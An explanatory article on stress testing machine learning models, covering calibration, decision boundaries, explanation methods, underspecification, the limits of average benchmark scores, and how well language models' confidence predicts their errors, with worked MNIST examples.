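# Stress testing machine learning models at their weak points, and how it complements explanation methods

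## Models, test scores, confidence and explanations: the background

In machine learning, stress testing means evaluating a trained model on inputs where it is likely to fail, rather than on a representative sample of the inputs it will receive. The tester either selects such inputs from existing data or creates new ones. Explanation methods instead start from one of the model's answers and identify which parts of the input produced it.

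A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. Suppose one is trained to tell handwritten 7s from handwritten 1s, and it gets 98% of its test pictures right. That figure is illustrative but realistic. *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity* (Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracies from 92.53% to 98.92% for small neural networks trained on this pair of digits and on four similar two-way tasks. The paper calls the network being examined for weaknesses the "model under test".

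### The test set and its score

The pictures come from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits that LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe in *THE MNIST DATABASE*. Each picture is a grid of 28 by 28 grey values. The collection has 60,000 pictures for training and another 10,000 for testing. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. A test set contains labelled examples that were not used in training, so the model cannot score well by memorising the answers. MNIST's makers also ensured that nobody's handwriting appears in both sets.

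*Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions* (Newman, Kilmer and Horesh, 2017) defines accuracy as the number of test images the model classifies correctly divided by the total number of test images. MNIST's test set holds 1,135 ones and 1,028 sevens, so the classifier sorts 2,163 images, and 98% accuracy means about 43 mistakes. Accuracy is the simplest example of an aggregate score, one number that averages a model's results over a whole test set or over several benchmarks (standard tests that many developers share). It determines only how many mistakes there are, so the 43 misclassified images could be unrelated scrawls or all the same kind of 7.

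The usefulness of the 98% score also depends on where the pictures came from. The data distribution is how likely each possible input is in the setting where people use or test the model. Nearly all possible 28-by-28 pictures are grey static, which has almost no chance of appearing on a form. Slanted 7s are common, and 7s lying on their side are rare.

MNIST's history shows how much this matters. The US standards institute NIST had collected digits from Census Bureau employees for training and from high-school students for testing. The employees' digits were much cleaner, and the students were far more likely to write a 7 with a bar through the stem, in the European way. Systems trained on the employees' digits made errors on fewer than 1% of further digits from the same source, but on roughly 10% of the students' digits. To make MNIST, LeCun and colleagues mixed the two sources half and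 half in both the training set and the test set.

So the 98% holds for new pictures from that same mixture. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat an ordinary test score as covering only aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution. It doesn't cover pictures from a post office in a country where everybody crosses their 7s. Robustness usually means how well a model's performance holds up when inputs change or come from a different source.

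### Confidence, calibration and the decision boundary

Besides picking a digit, the classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual conversion, softmax, raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If the scores are 2 for "7" and 0 for "1", the probability of "7" is 88%. A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer. With two classes, it cannot fall below 50%.

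Nothing in that arithmetic guarantees that the model is right 88% of the time when it outputs 88%. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(answer is correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1,

so that of 100 answers at 80%, one expects 80 to be right. The definition applies to groups of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, as Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, and any confidence short of certainty is then off by something; ten answers at 70%, seven of them right, are perfectly calibrated as a set.

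The expected calibration error is a common measure of the mismatch. To calculate it, testers sort the answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers.

Suppose the 7-or-1 classifier has 99% confidence on 2,063 of its test pictures and 77% on the other 100, and makes 20 mistakes in the large group and 23 in the small one. Its error rates are then about 1% and 23%, which match its confidence, so its calibration is nearly perfect. Now suppose a second classifier makes the same 43 mistakes but has 99% confidence on every picture. Its expected calibration error is still only about one percentage point, because 98% of its answers are right, but its confidence gives no warning of any of the 43 mistakes. A wrong answer given with high confidence is called a high-confidence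 error or an unknown unknown, and even the well-calibrated classifier makes 20 of them.

Real networks vary in how well calibrated they are. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design, whose average confidence was close to its accuracy, with a 110-layer network that was more accurate but substantially overconfident. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image classifiers of its day were among the best calibrated. A calibrated model can also lose its calibration when the conditions of use drift away from those of training, a problem that *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) addresses.

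Somewhere between the clear 7s and the clear 1s are pictures that get 50% for each digit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one answer to the other. One can imagine a map on which similar pictures lie close together, with the 7s on one side, the 1s on the other, and the boundary as the line between them. (The real thing is a surface in a space of 784 dimensions, one for each pixel.)

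A test set only loosely determines where that surface lies. *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (2026) reports that a flat surface can separate the 7s from all the other digits in MNIST's test set, but not in its training set, which is six times as large. A boundary that looks adequate on a small sample may therefore misclassify some images in a larger one.

Much of the boundary is also of no practical interest. *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a classifier for corgis and loaves of bread. Anyone can distort an arbitrary picture until the classifier outputs 50% for each, but the result is usually a picture that would almost never occur in practice. *Bayes-TrEx* instead looks for pictures that are both ambiguous to the classifier and likely under the data distribution. A weak point is an input, or a kind of input, on which a model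 is unsure or often wrong. Weak points therefore include high-confidence errors, which can lie far from the boundary.

### Generators

Testers often get plausible pictures near the boundary from a generator, a model that produces new inputs resembling real ones. A generator turns a short numerical code into a picture, and the space of all such codes is its latent space. Searching among short codes is much easier than searching among all possible grids of pixels, most of which look like static. Booth and colleagues searched a latent space for digits that a classifier would place halfway between 1 and 7. The classifier's confidence in the pictures they found averaged 49% for each digit.

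Generated images vary in quality. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far a set of generated images is from real images, and lower is better. Two MNIST generators trained by Booth and colleagues scored 11.83 and 72.33, and the second is of a type that makes blurrier digits. A generator may also produce an invalid input, one that could not occur in the task or has no correct answer, such as a squiggle that is neither a 7 nor a 1. It makes little sense to fault a classifier for its answer to such an input.

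### Local explanations

A local explanation describes which parts of one input drove the model's output. For pictures, it is often a saliency map, a heat map of influential pixels. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compute this map by taking a derivative for each pixel, which measures how fast the raw score for "7" changes as that pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker. The size of the derivative, ignoring its sign, sets the pixel's brightness on the map. On an ordinary 7, the top bar would ideally light up, since a 7 without its bar looks much like a 1. The calculation approximates the network with a linear function near the picture, so it describes the effect of small changes and may be a poor guide to large ones.

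SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides up the output itself. It starts from the model's average output, the prediction one would make knowing nothing about the input. Each feature (a pixel, say, or a larger part of the picture) then gets credit for a share of the move from that average to the actual output, and the shares add up:

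output = average output + share of feature 1 + … + share of feature *M*.

A feature's contribution depends on which other features are already known, so SHAP averages it over every order in which the features could be revealed. Suppose the classifier's average output for "7" is 48%, and it gives a particular picture 96%. Suppose also that knowing only the top bar would raise the output from 48% to 90%, and knowing only the slanted stem would raise it to 58%. If the bar comes first, it adds 42 points and the stem adds the remaining 6. If the stem comes first, it adds 10 and the bar adds 38. The averages are 40 points for the bar and 8 for the stem, which together make up the 48 points between 48% and 96%. With hundreds of pixels there are far too many orders to go through, so practical versions of SHAP estimate the shares.

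### Stress tests

The term "stress test" comes from engineering, where engineers load a part or structure beyond its normal operating capacity, often until it breaks, to find its limits and how it fails. Bank supervisors run stress tests on paper. They estimate what would happen to a bank if, for example, unemployment jumped or share prices collapsed, and whether its capital would cover the losses. The scenarios should be extreme but plausible. In 2014, 25 banks failed a European Banking Authority stress test.

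Definitions of stress testing in machine learning differ slightly. Gomes and colleagues describe it as evaluation under challenging conditions, which include inputs from outside the training distribution, adversarial inputs (deliberately altered to cause a mistake), and inputs that are ambiguous for the model alone or for people too. D'Amour and colleagues describe a stress test as observing a model's outputs on specifically designed inputs to check an explicit expectation about how the model should behave.

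Stress tests can be divided into three types. The first compares a model's performance across slices, which are groups of inputs that share a describable property, such as crossed and uncrossed 7s. The second measures performance on data that differs from the training data in a specific way, for instance because noise has been added to every picture. The third alters a single input in a way that should not affect the output and checks whether the output changes. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study on prostate cancer, lists the same three types.

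All of these differ from an ordinary test set in how the inputs are selected. Here, a stress test is an evaluation on inputs that a tester chose or made because they expected the model to do badly on them. (D'Amour and colleagues use the term a little more broadly and would include a comparison of slices even if nobody expected trouble in any of them.) A stress-test score therefore doesn't estimate how often a model fails in use. For example, the 7-or-1 classifier could score 98% on the test set and 60% on a batch of smudged, crossed 7s.

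The first of two remaining questions is what people can learn from a model's weak points that they can't learn from its average score. The average is enough for someone who only wants to know how often the classifier errs on images like those in MNIST, so stress testing has to be justified by some other need.

A person who has explanation methods may still need stress tests to find inputs worth explaining. Booth and colleagues observe that using methods such as saliency maps involves two steps, finding an interesting input and then explaining the model's response to it, and that research had concentrated on the second step while simply taking inputs from the test set. They searched the test sets of MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures and a set of computer-drawn scenes, and found few ambiguous pictures and few high-confidence errors. Most of those they did find were mislabeled.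 Someone who explains only the model's answers on the test set will therefore see few of its real failures. This raises the question of whether stress tests supply better inputs to explain or only stranger ones.

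## What an average test score leaves out

An average test score doesn't show which inputs a model gets wrong. A test set of ordinary size also misses rare failures, and models with equal scores can behave differently on inputs unlike those in the test. How much these limits matter depends on what the score is for, and for some purposes the average is the right number to use.

### Where the errors fall

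Suppose 1% of a classifier's inputs are crossed 7s, and it gets only 60% of them right. If it gets 98.4% of everything else right, its overall accuracy is

0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 98.4% = 98.0%.

On a test of 10,000 pictures, that means 40 mistakes among 100 crossed 7s and about 158 among the other 9,900. Even if the classifier got every crossed 7 wrong, its overall accuracy would fall only to 97.4%. Raising its accuracy on crossed 7s to 98.4% would raise overall accuracy by less than 0.4 points. On the 2,163 ones and sevens in MNIST's test set, chance typically moves a 98% score by about 0.3 points, so a developer who compared only the average scores before and after the repair could easily miss the improvement.

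The same thing happens when developers shrink a language model by pruning it, or removing some of its weights or other parts. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2025) report that one subset of inputs always accounts for most of the lost accuracy, and that this cannot be seen from the mean.

A tester who suspects crossed 7s can score them separately. What to separate is less obvious in a language-model benchmark with thousands of questions on many topics. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes a measure called HARMONY, which runs from 0 to 1 and is meant to be high when a model's overall score represents its performance across a benchmark's topics.

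The calculation starts by grouping the questions. Two questions count as similar if the model under test assigns similar probabilities to possible answers on both. A clustering algorithm uses these similarities to form between 2 and 20 groups, picking the number that makes the groups most compact and distinct. Group *i* has a share *w*ᵢ of the questions and an accuracy *a*ᵢ, and the overall accuracy is μ. The group then gets a weight

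*p*ᵢ ∝ *w*ᵢ × exp(−((*a*ᵢ − μ) / *b*)²),

scaled so that all the weights add up to 1. Large groups get more weight, and groups whose accuracy is far from the overall figure get less. The constant *b* sets how quickly the weight drops. It is 1.4826 times the median distance between the groups' accuracies and their own median, with a minimum of 2 percentage points. HARMONY is the entropy of the weights divided by its largest possible value:

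*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ) / log *k*.

It equals 1 when all *k* groups have the same weight and approaches 0 when one group has nearly all of it.

A high HARMONY doesn't mean that a model is about equally good at everything, so anyone who wants to know that still needs its accuracy on each topic. Suppose there are four topics of equal size and three models, each with an overall accuracy of 70%. A model that scores 95%, 95%, 70% and 20% on the topics has a HARMONY of about 0.53. One that scores 90%, 80%, 60% and 50% gets 0.97, which is higher than the 0.92 of one that scores 72%, 70%, 70% and 68%. This odd result comes from *b*, which grows with the spread of the accuracies. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi distinguish HARMONY from measures such as variance, which capture how large the differences are.

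Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed HARMONY for 36 models from five families (Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-3 and OLMo 2) on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Eleven of the benchmarks test reasoning, two mathematics, five knowledge, and one whether models avoid common falsehoods. HARMONY varied widely between benchmarks. On benchmarks where its average was low, it also tended to vary more from model to model.

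Uzunoğlu and colleagues then rebalanced the benchmarks by deleting questions very similar to others, which thins out over-represented topics. Scores on high-HARMONY benchmarks stayed about the same, while scores on low-HARMONY ones often shifted by statistically significant amounts. For example, scores were fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but not on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. The paper graphs the shifts but gives no summary figure. The larger shifts might have been a side effect of deleting more questions from low-HARMONY benchmarks, so they repeated the exercise with the same deletion rate for every benchmark, from 10% to 50%. They found the same pattern, with little further movement beyond about 30%.

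A rebalanced score isn't always better, though. Thinning out the questions on one topic corrects the score if the benchmark has so many of them by accident, but distorts it if users really do ask about that topic most.

The breakdown of 102 college physics questions from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, is easier to interpret. Qwen3-14B beats the smaller Qwen3-4B by 69.6% to 58.8%. Converted from percentages into numbers of questions, the results of Uzunoğlu and colleagues look like this:

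| Topic | Questions | Qwen3-4B correct | Qwen3-14B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum mechanics | 23 | 15 | 17 |
| Classical physics | 21 | 10 | 13 |
| Physical phenomena and applications | 17 | 2 | 10 |
| Special relativity | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| Solid-state physics | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Thermodynamics | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Electromagnetism | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| All | 102 | 60 | 71 |

Eight of the larger model's 11 extra correct answers come from a single topic. The paper instead emphasises that the smaller model does better on special relativity and electromagnetism, but it leads by just two questions on the first and one on the second.

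More questions per topic would help. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) had language models write questions from textbooks, chapter by chapter. Their machine-learning benchmark has 970 questions. Two well-known harder benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, have 85 and 21 on the subject. The researchers also measured how evenly each set covers the chapters, again using entropy scaled to a maximum of 1. The new benchmark scored 0.98, MMLU-Pro 0.81 and Humanity's Last Exam 0.68.

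Islam and colleagues tested 12 models and found that the ranking by average accuracy often differed from the ranking on individual chapters. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, for example, did well in most areas but came last among the open models on online and sequential learning. They conclude that average scores hide meaningful differences, but some of the differences in ranking must be noise. Their three benchmarks have 1,854 questions from 84 chapters, or about 22 per chapter. A model that can answer 70% of such questions will often score 60% or 80% on a set of 22, so the rankings would change from chapter to chapter even if no model had particular strengths.

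### Failures too rare for the test set

Some faults occur so seldom that a test set may not contain a single example. If a model fails in a certain way on one input in 20,000, the chance that 10,000 random inputs include no such failure is

(1 − 1/20,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.61.

There is another 30% chance that the failure turns up exactly once. If the model is 98% accurate, that failure would be one of about 200 mistakes, and nobody would have much reason to look at it. If the model handled a million inputs a day, it would make the same mistake about 50 times a day.

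A related calculation gives the most that a clean test can establish. Suppose a model gets through *n* random inputs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of that happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. So after *n* trials with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

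After 10,000 inputs with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,300. To lower that bound to 1 in 20,000, a tester needs 60,000 inputs with no failures, six times as many as in MNIST's test set. The rule assumes that the inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs the model will get in use, and that the tester would recognise a failure.

A tester who knows where to look needs far fewer inputs. Suppose the fault affects only smudged, crossed 7s, which make up one input in 200, and the classifier fails on one in 100 of these. The overall failure rate is still 1 in 20,000, but testing 300 smudged, crossed 7s would reveal the fault with 95% probability, while random sampling would need 60,000 pictures. This reduction is the main statistical argument for stress tests. It depends on someone guessing the right kind of picture or having a way to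 search for it, and 300 tests without a failure would limit the estimated failure rate only for smudged, crossed 7s.

### Equal scores, different models

A much larger test set would catch more rare faults, but if it came from the same source as the training data, it wouldn't show how a model would behave on other data. D'Amour and colleagues described this problem in 2020 and called it underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on an ordinary test set but differ in other ways. Arbitrary details of the training run determine which of these models a developer gets.

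One of their illustrations is a simple model of an epidemic with two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and *D*, the average number of days for which a person is infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D* per day. This rate is 0.2 both when β is 0.3 and *D* is 10 and when β is 0.7 and *D* is 2, so the two possibilities can't be told apart from early case counts. Yet at the peak, 30% of the population is infectious with the first pair and less than 5% with the second.

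To look for the same problem in real systems, D'Amour and colleagues trained a model several times, changing only small details between runs. Often they changed just the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting values and other chance elements of training. They checked that the copies had nearly the same ordinary test score, then stress tested them all. Across the experiments, they used all three types of stress test: comparing slices, shifting the data and altering single inputs.

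One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test set, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Their scores varied less on other tests, such as ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions, where the standard deviation was only 0.2 points. Even when their scores were similar, the copies often gave different answers. On average, two copies disagreed on about 16% of the ordinary test pictures and 51% of the ObjectNet ones.

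The researchers trained five copies of BERT, a language model from Google, and adapted each one 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. The stress test switched the pronoun's gender in sentences where other clues settle the answer. They measured how much this changed each model's answers for various occupations, and compared the changes with the share of workers in each occupation who are women. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some models relied on gender stereotypes much more than others, and their ordinary scores gave almost no indication of which ones did.

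The medical results vary in strength. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. Fifteen models that predict kidney injury from hospital records had similar ordinary scores, but their performance fell by different amounts when researchers changed the time of day in the records and removed blood tests irrelevant to the diagnosis.

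The evidence from a classifier of skin conditions is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether ten copies of the classifier differed more than chance would produce within each of four skin types, and only one type gave a low p-value, 0.03. With four independent tests, the probability of at least one value that low is about 11% even if chance explains all the differences. They call this result exploratory.

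Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of training data in which the wrong cue predicts the right answer. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks did predict the diagnosis in the data, so any model trained to score well would tend to use them. With underspecification, the data also allow a better model with the same score, and training may or may not find it. Correcting the fault therefore need not reduce accuracy. In a preliminary test, a kidney model trained without the time stamps scored as well as one trained with them.

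A stress-test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to every model with the same design, so developers should repeat the test after retraining. They also can't assume that a model that does well on one stress test will do well on another. Among 100 BERT models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, results on different stress tests were mostly only weakly correlated.

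### Missing answers and wrong answers

A language model's accuracy score also combines different kinds of failure. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (Yang and Hou, 2026) examined 2,550 responses from three Qwen and two DeepSeek models to mathematics problems and school science questions. Some responses were limited to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) and others to 8,192. Under the shorter limit, 49 of the Qwen models' 450 mathematics responses stopped before reaching a final answer, compared with 5 of the DeepSeek models' 300. None of the science responses did. An ordinary scorer would mark these unfinished responses as wrong.

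Responses that run out of tokens before reaching an answer may need a different remedy from wrong answers, since a longer limit might be enough. When the DeepSeek models had 8,192 tokens for the same problems, they reached an answer in all five cases where they had run out under the shorter limit, and three of those answers were right. Yang and Hou didn't run the Qwen models on mathematics with the longer limit, so it is unclear how many of their 49 unfinished responses would have reached a correct answer.

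The comparison between the Qwen and DeepSeek families also depended on how answers were marked. An automatic scorer put Qwen 7.9 points ahead on mathematics under the shorter limit. Three language models then re-examined the answers that the scorer had rejected. When an answer counted as right only if all three agreed, DeepSeek was 6.9 points ahead.

Yang and Hou caution against treating this as a fair comparison, because the re-check covered 70 of DeepSeek's 75 apparent failures and only 24 of Qwen's 77. Of the 53 Qwen failures left out, 49 were unfinished responses with no final answer to re-check, and the other four are too few to change the gap by even one point. The token limit is a more serious problem, because 10.9% of Qwen's responses were unfinished, compared with 1.7% of DeepSeek's. That 9.2-point difference is larger than DeepSeek's whole lead, so neither average shows which family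 is better at mathematics.

### When the average is the right number

None of this makes the average useless. If the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs a model will meet, and every mistake costs about the same, then the error rate is what determines the expected loss:

expected loss = number of inputs × error rate × cost per mistake.

A post office that reads a million digits a day with 98% accuracy, and spends 10 cents fixing each mistake, should expect to spend $2,000 a day on corrections. That total is the same whether or not the mistakes are concentrated in crossed 7s. A classifier with 97.5% accuracy on every kind of digit would treat people's handwriting more evenly, but it would cost $500 a day more.

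The calculation fails if the test data don't match the data in use, as with the systems that made ten times as many errors on students' handwriting as on Census employees'. It also has to change if some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose each mistake on a crossed 7 does 100 times as much harm as any other. With the earlier figures, that 1% slice accounts for 96% of the expected harm. One can still take an average by weighting each mistake by its harm, but this requires a decent estimate of the error rate on crossed 7s, and 1% of MNIST's ones and sevens is only about 22 pictures. For people who don't accept that a gain for one group can make up for a loss to another, even a weighted average is the wrong measure, and the score on the worst slice is more relevant.

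Averages are also harder to cherry-pick than stress test results. On a fixed test set every item counts, and other people can run the same test. A stress tester chooses which inputs to create and which slices to report. Someone who compares two equally good models on 20 independent slices, at the usual 5% significance threshold, has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference that isn't real.

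That advantage is smaller when developers can choose which benchmarks to include in the average, or when models were trained on the questions. Islam and colleagues looked for signs of such training by hiding one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asking three leading models to guess it. The models guessed correctly much more often on older public benchmarks than on the newly written questions, which suggests that they had memorised some of the older questions.

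Large differences in average accuracy often carry over to harder inputs. D'Amour and colleagues tested a larger image classifier that was trained on far more pictures than ResNet-50. It scored 86.2% on the ordinary ImageNet test, about ten points above ResNet-50, and 55.5% on the pixelated pictures, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. The ordinary score would therefore have been a reliable guide for choosing between those two designs. But small differences in ordinary accuracy among the 50 copies of ResNet-50 were almost no help in predicting which copy would do best on the pixelated pictures.

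## Which inputs count as a model's weak points

Since models with the same design and score can fail on different inputs, testers have to find the weak points of each trained model separately. They can look for inputs on which the model has low confidence, inputs near its decision boundary, inputs with high loss, or slices of the data with a high error rate. These criteria often pick out different inputs, and they require different information. A tester can compute confidence from the model's output alone, but needs the correct answers to compute loss and error rates.

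### Confidence, distance, loss and error rates

When there are more than two possible answers, testers look not only at confidence (the top probability) but also at the margin, which is the gap between the top two probabilities, and the entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread over more answers. If *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₖ are the probabilities from largest to smallest, then

top probability = *p*₁

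margin = *p*₁ − *p*₂

entropy = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ).

Suppose a digit classifier gives picture A 50% for "7", 45% for "1" and 5% for "9", and gives picture B 50%, 25% and 25%.

| Measure | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 50% | 50% |
| Margin | 5 points | 25 points |
| Entropy | 1.23 bits | 1.50 bits |

The top probabilities are equal, but the classifier is less sure about A by margin and less sure about B by entropy. The margin is therefore more useful for finding confusion between two particular digits. With only two classes, all three measures rank inputs the same way.

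A language model builds an answer out of many tokens, so the answer has no single top probability. Researchers instead estimate the model's confidence by averaging the token probabilities, asking the model to state a percentage, or asking the same question several times and checking how often the answers agree.

The distance to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change to an input that switches the model's answer. It can differ a lot between inputs that the model classifies with the same confidence. If the raw scores for "7" and "1" are *s* apart, and the most effective small change narrows that gap by *g* per unit, the distance is roughly *s*/*g*. Two pictures with a gap of 2 both get 88% for "7". If *g* is 0.5 for one picture and 4 for the other, the first is about 4 units from the boundary and the second about half a unit.

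Loss is the penalty that training tries to minimise. For a classifier, it is usually −ln(probability of the correct answer). If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 88%, the loss is 0.13, and at 50% it is 0.69. If a two-class model gives the wrong answer a probability of 99%, the loss is 4.6. Sorting inputs from highest to lowest loss therefore puts high-confidence errors first, while sorting from least to most confident puts them last. A clear 7 mislabelled as a 1 also gets a high loss, so testers have to check the labels.

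An error rate describes a group of inputs rather than a single one. If a classifier gets 60% of crossed 7s right, crossed 7s are still a weak point. The model's confidence on them could be high or low.

### Confidence and correctness together

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five language models before and after post-training, the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They used 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%. These are the results for Mistral-7B:

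| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 2,378 before, 4,133 after | 97 before, 1,366 after |
| Less confident | 9,256 before, 5,125 after | 10,525 before, 11,605 after |

Each cell is useful to a tester in a different way:

- Confident right answers mostly confirm that the model works, although it may be relying on a cue that won't always be there, such as the surgeons' ink marks.
- Confident wrong answers show where the model has learned something false or is missing a distinction. A system that sends only doubtful answers to a person will let them through.
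- Less confident wrong answers are the errors such a system can catch. More training data may fix them, unless the question has no single answer.
- Less confident right answers may be fragile, and could change after retraining. They also cost money if a person has to check them all.

Before post-training, 3.9% of Mistral-7B's confident answers were wrong, about what a confidence of 95% or more implies. Afterwards, 25% were wrong. The number of confident errors rose 14-fold, partly because the model gave more than twice as many confident answers. Across the five models, the number of confident errors rose between 10-fold and 35-fold. Huang and colleagues also tested three post-trained models without chat formatting, and these still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the versions without post-training.

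Even so, confidence remained informative. After post-training, 69% of Mistral-7B's less confident answers were wrong, compared with 25% of its confident ones.

### How well confidence predicts errors

The AUROC is a common measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For example, if the right answers have 90%, 80% and 60% confidence and the wrong ones have 85% and 50%, the right answer has higher confidence in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.67.

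To find weak points, a tester needs only a good ranking of answers by confidence, but someone deciding whether to rely on a particular answer also needs calibration. Subtracting 20 points from every answer's confidence would ruin a model's calibration without changing its AUROC, because their ranking would stay the same.

Recent language models tend to be better at ranking than at calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) tested five open models on seven tasks. It measured confidence by the probabilities the models gave to class labels, or to "yes" when asked whether their answer was correct. The average AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.81, but the expected calibration error was between 11 and 26 percentage points. More training on correct answers raised one model's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88 and cut its calibration error from 16 points to 3. Reinforcement learning, which rewards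 good answers rather than training the model to match the frequencies in the data, made confidence less reliable.

An experiment in August 2026 found a much larger calibration error on research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures for which it rated its chance of success at 50% or more. Of the 87 conjectures left after exclusions, it resolved nine, or 10.3%, compared with an average stated chance of 61.7%. It resolved 4 of the 17 it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71, but with only nine successes, a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.9, so the evidence that the model could rank the problems is weak.

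How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy can depend on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models had an average stated confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic questions but underconfident on easier science and reading questions. When they guessed a person's age at death, the average stated chance of being within one year was 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. Since stress tests use hard inputs on purpose, a model's calibration on an ordinary test is likely to be a poor guide to its calibration on a stress test.

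*ConfidenceBench*, by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), grades models by their Brier score, which is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A wrong answer at 90% adds 0.81 to the total, and one at 30% adds only 0.09. Guessing at random on four-option questions and always stating 25% would average 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer. *ConfidenceBench* emphasises that the most accurate model, Gemini, was not the best calibrated, but the two models' Brier scores are tied to three decimal places. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it isn't a pure measure of calibration.

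Confidence is least helpful when a model lacks information and nothing indicates that it is missing. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested models on questions that depended on a definition they didn't have. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, stated confidence and two measures of agreement between repeated answers all had an AUROC of about 0.62. Expressions of doubt in the wording of answers are even less informative. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), they had an AUROC of 0.56, and 75.3% of wrong answers contained none.

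Confident errors are more common in some models than in others. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) asked three models financial questions and treated an answer as confident if eight further attempts all agreed. Confident errors made up 19% of answers from Qwen3-8B, 14% from Gemma-2-9B and 5% from Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen was the most accurate of the three, at 69.9%, but nearly two-thirds of its mistakes were confident, compared with about one in eight for Llama, which was 60.1% accurate. A tester who examined only doubtful answers would therefore miss most of Qwen's mistakes, even though the same method would find most of Llama's.

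Lack of knowledge is not the only cause of confident errors. *HACK* (2025) looked at false answers about facts that the models got right in other contexts, and found that 9% to 43% of these answers came with high certainty. By contrast, the larger models in *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) made relatively few confident errors overall, though they often made them on the hardest linguistic phenomena.

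### When doubt is the right response

Low confidence isn't always a weakness, because sometimes the input itself is ambiguous, as with a squiggle that half of all readers would call a 7 and half a 1. This is data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, and further training can't remove it. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, occurs when there is a clear answer but the model hasn't learned enough to find it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mainly on English that has low confidence in a language with little training data. More data in that language would help reduce this uncertainty.

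A 50% output from one classifier could mean either ambiguity or ignorance. Comparing several classifiers can help to tell them apart, because

entropy of the average output = average entropy of the outputs + disagreement.

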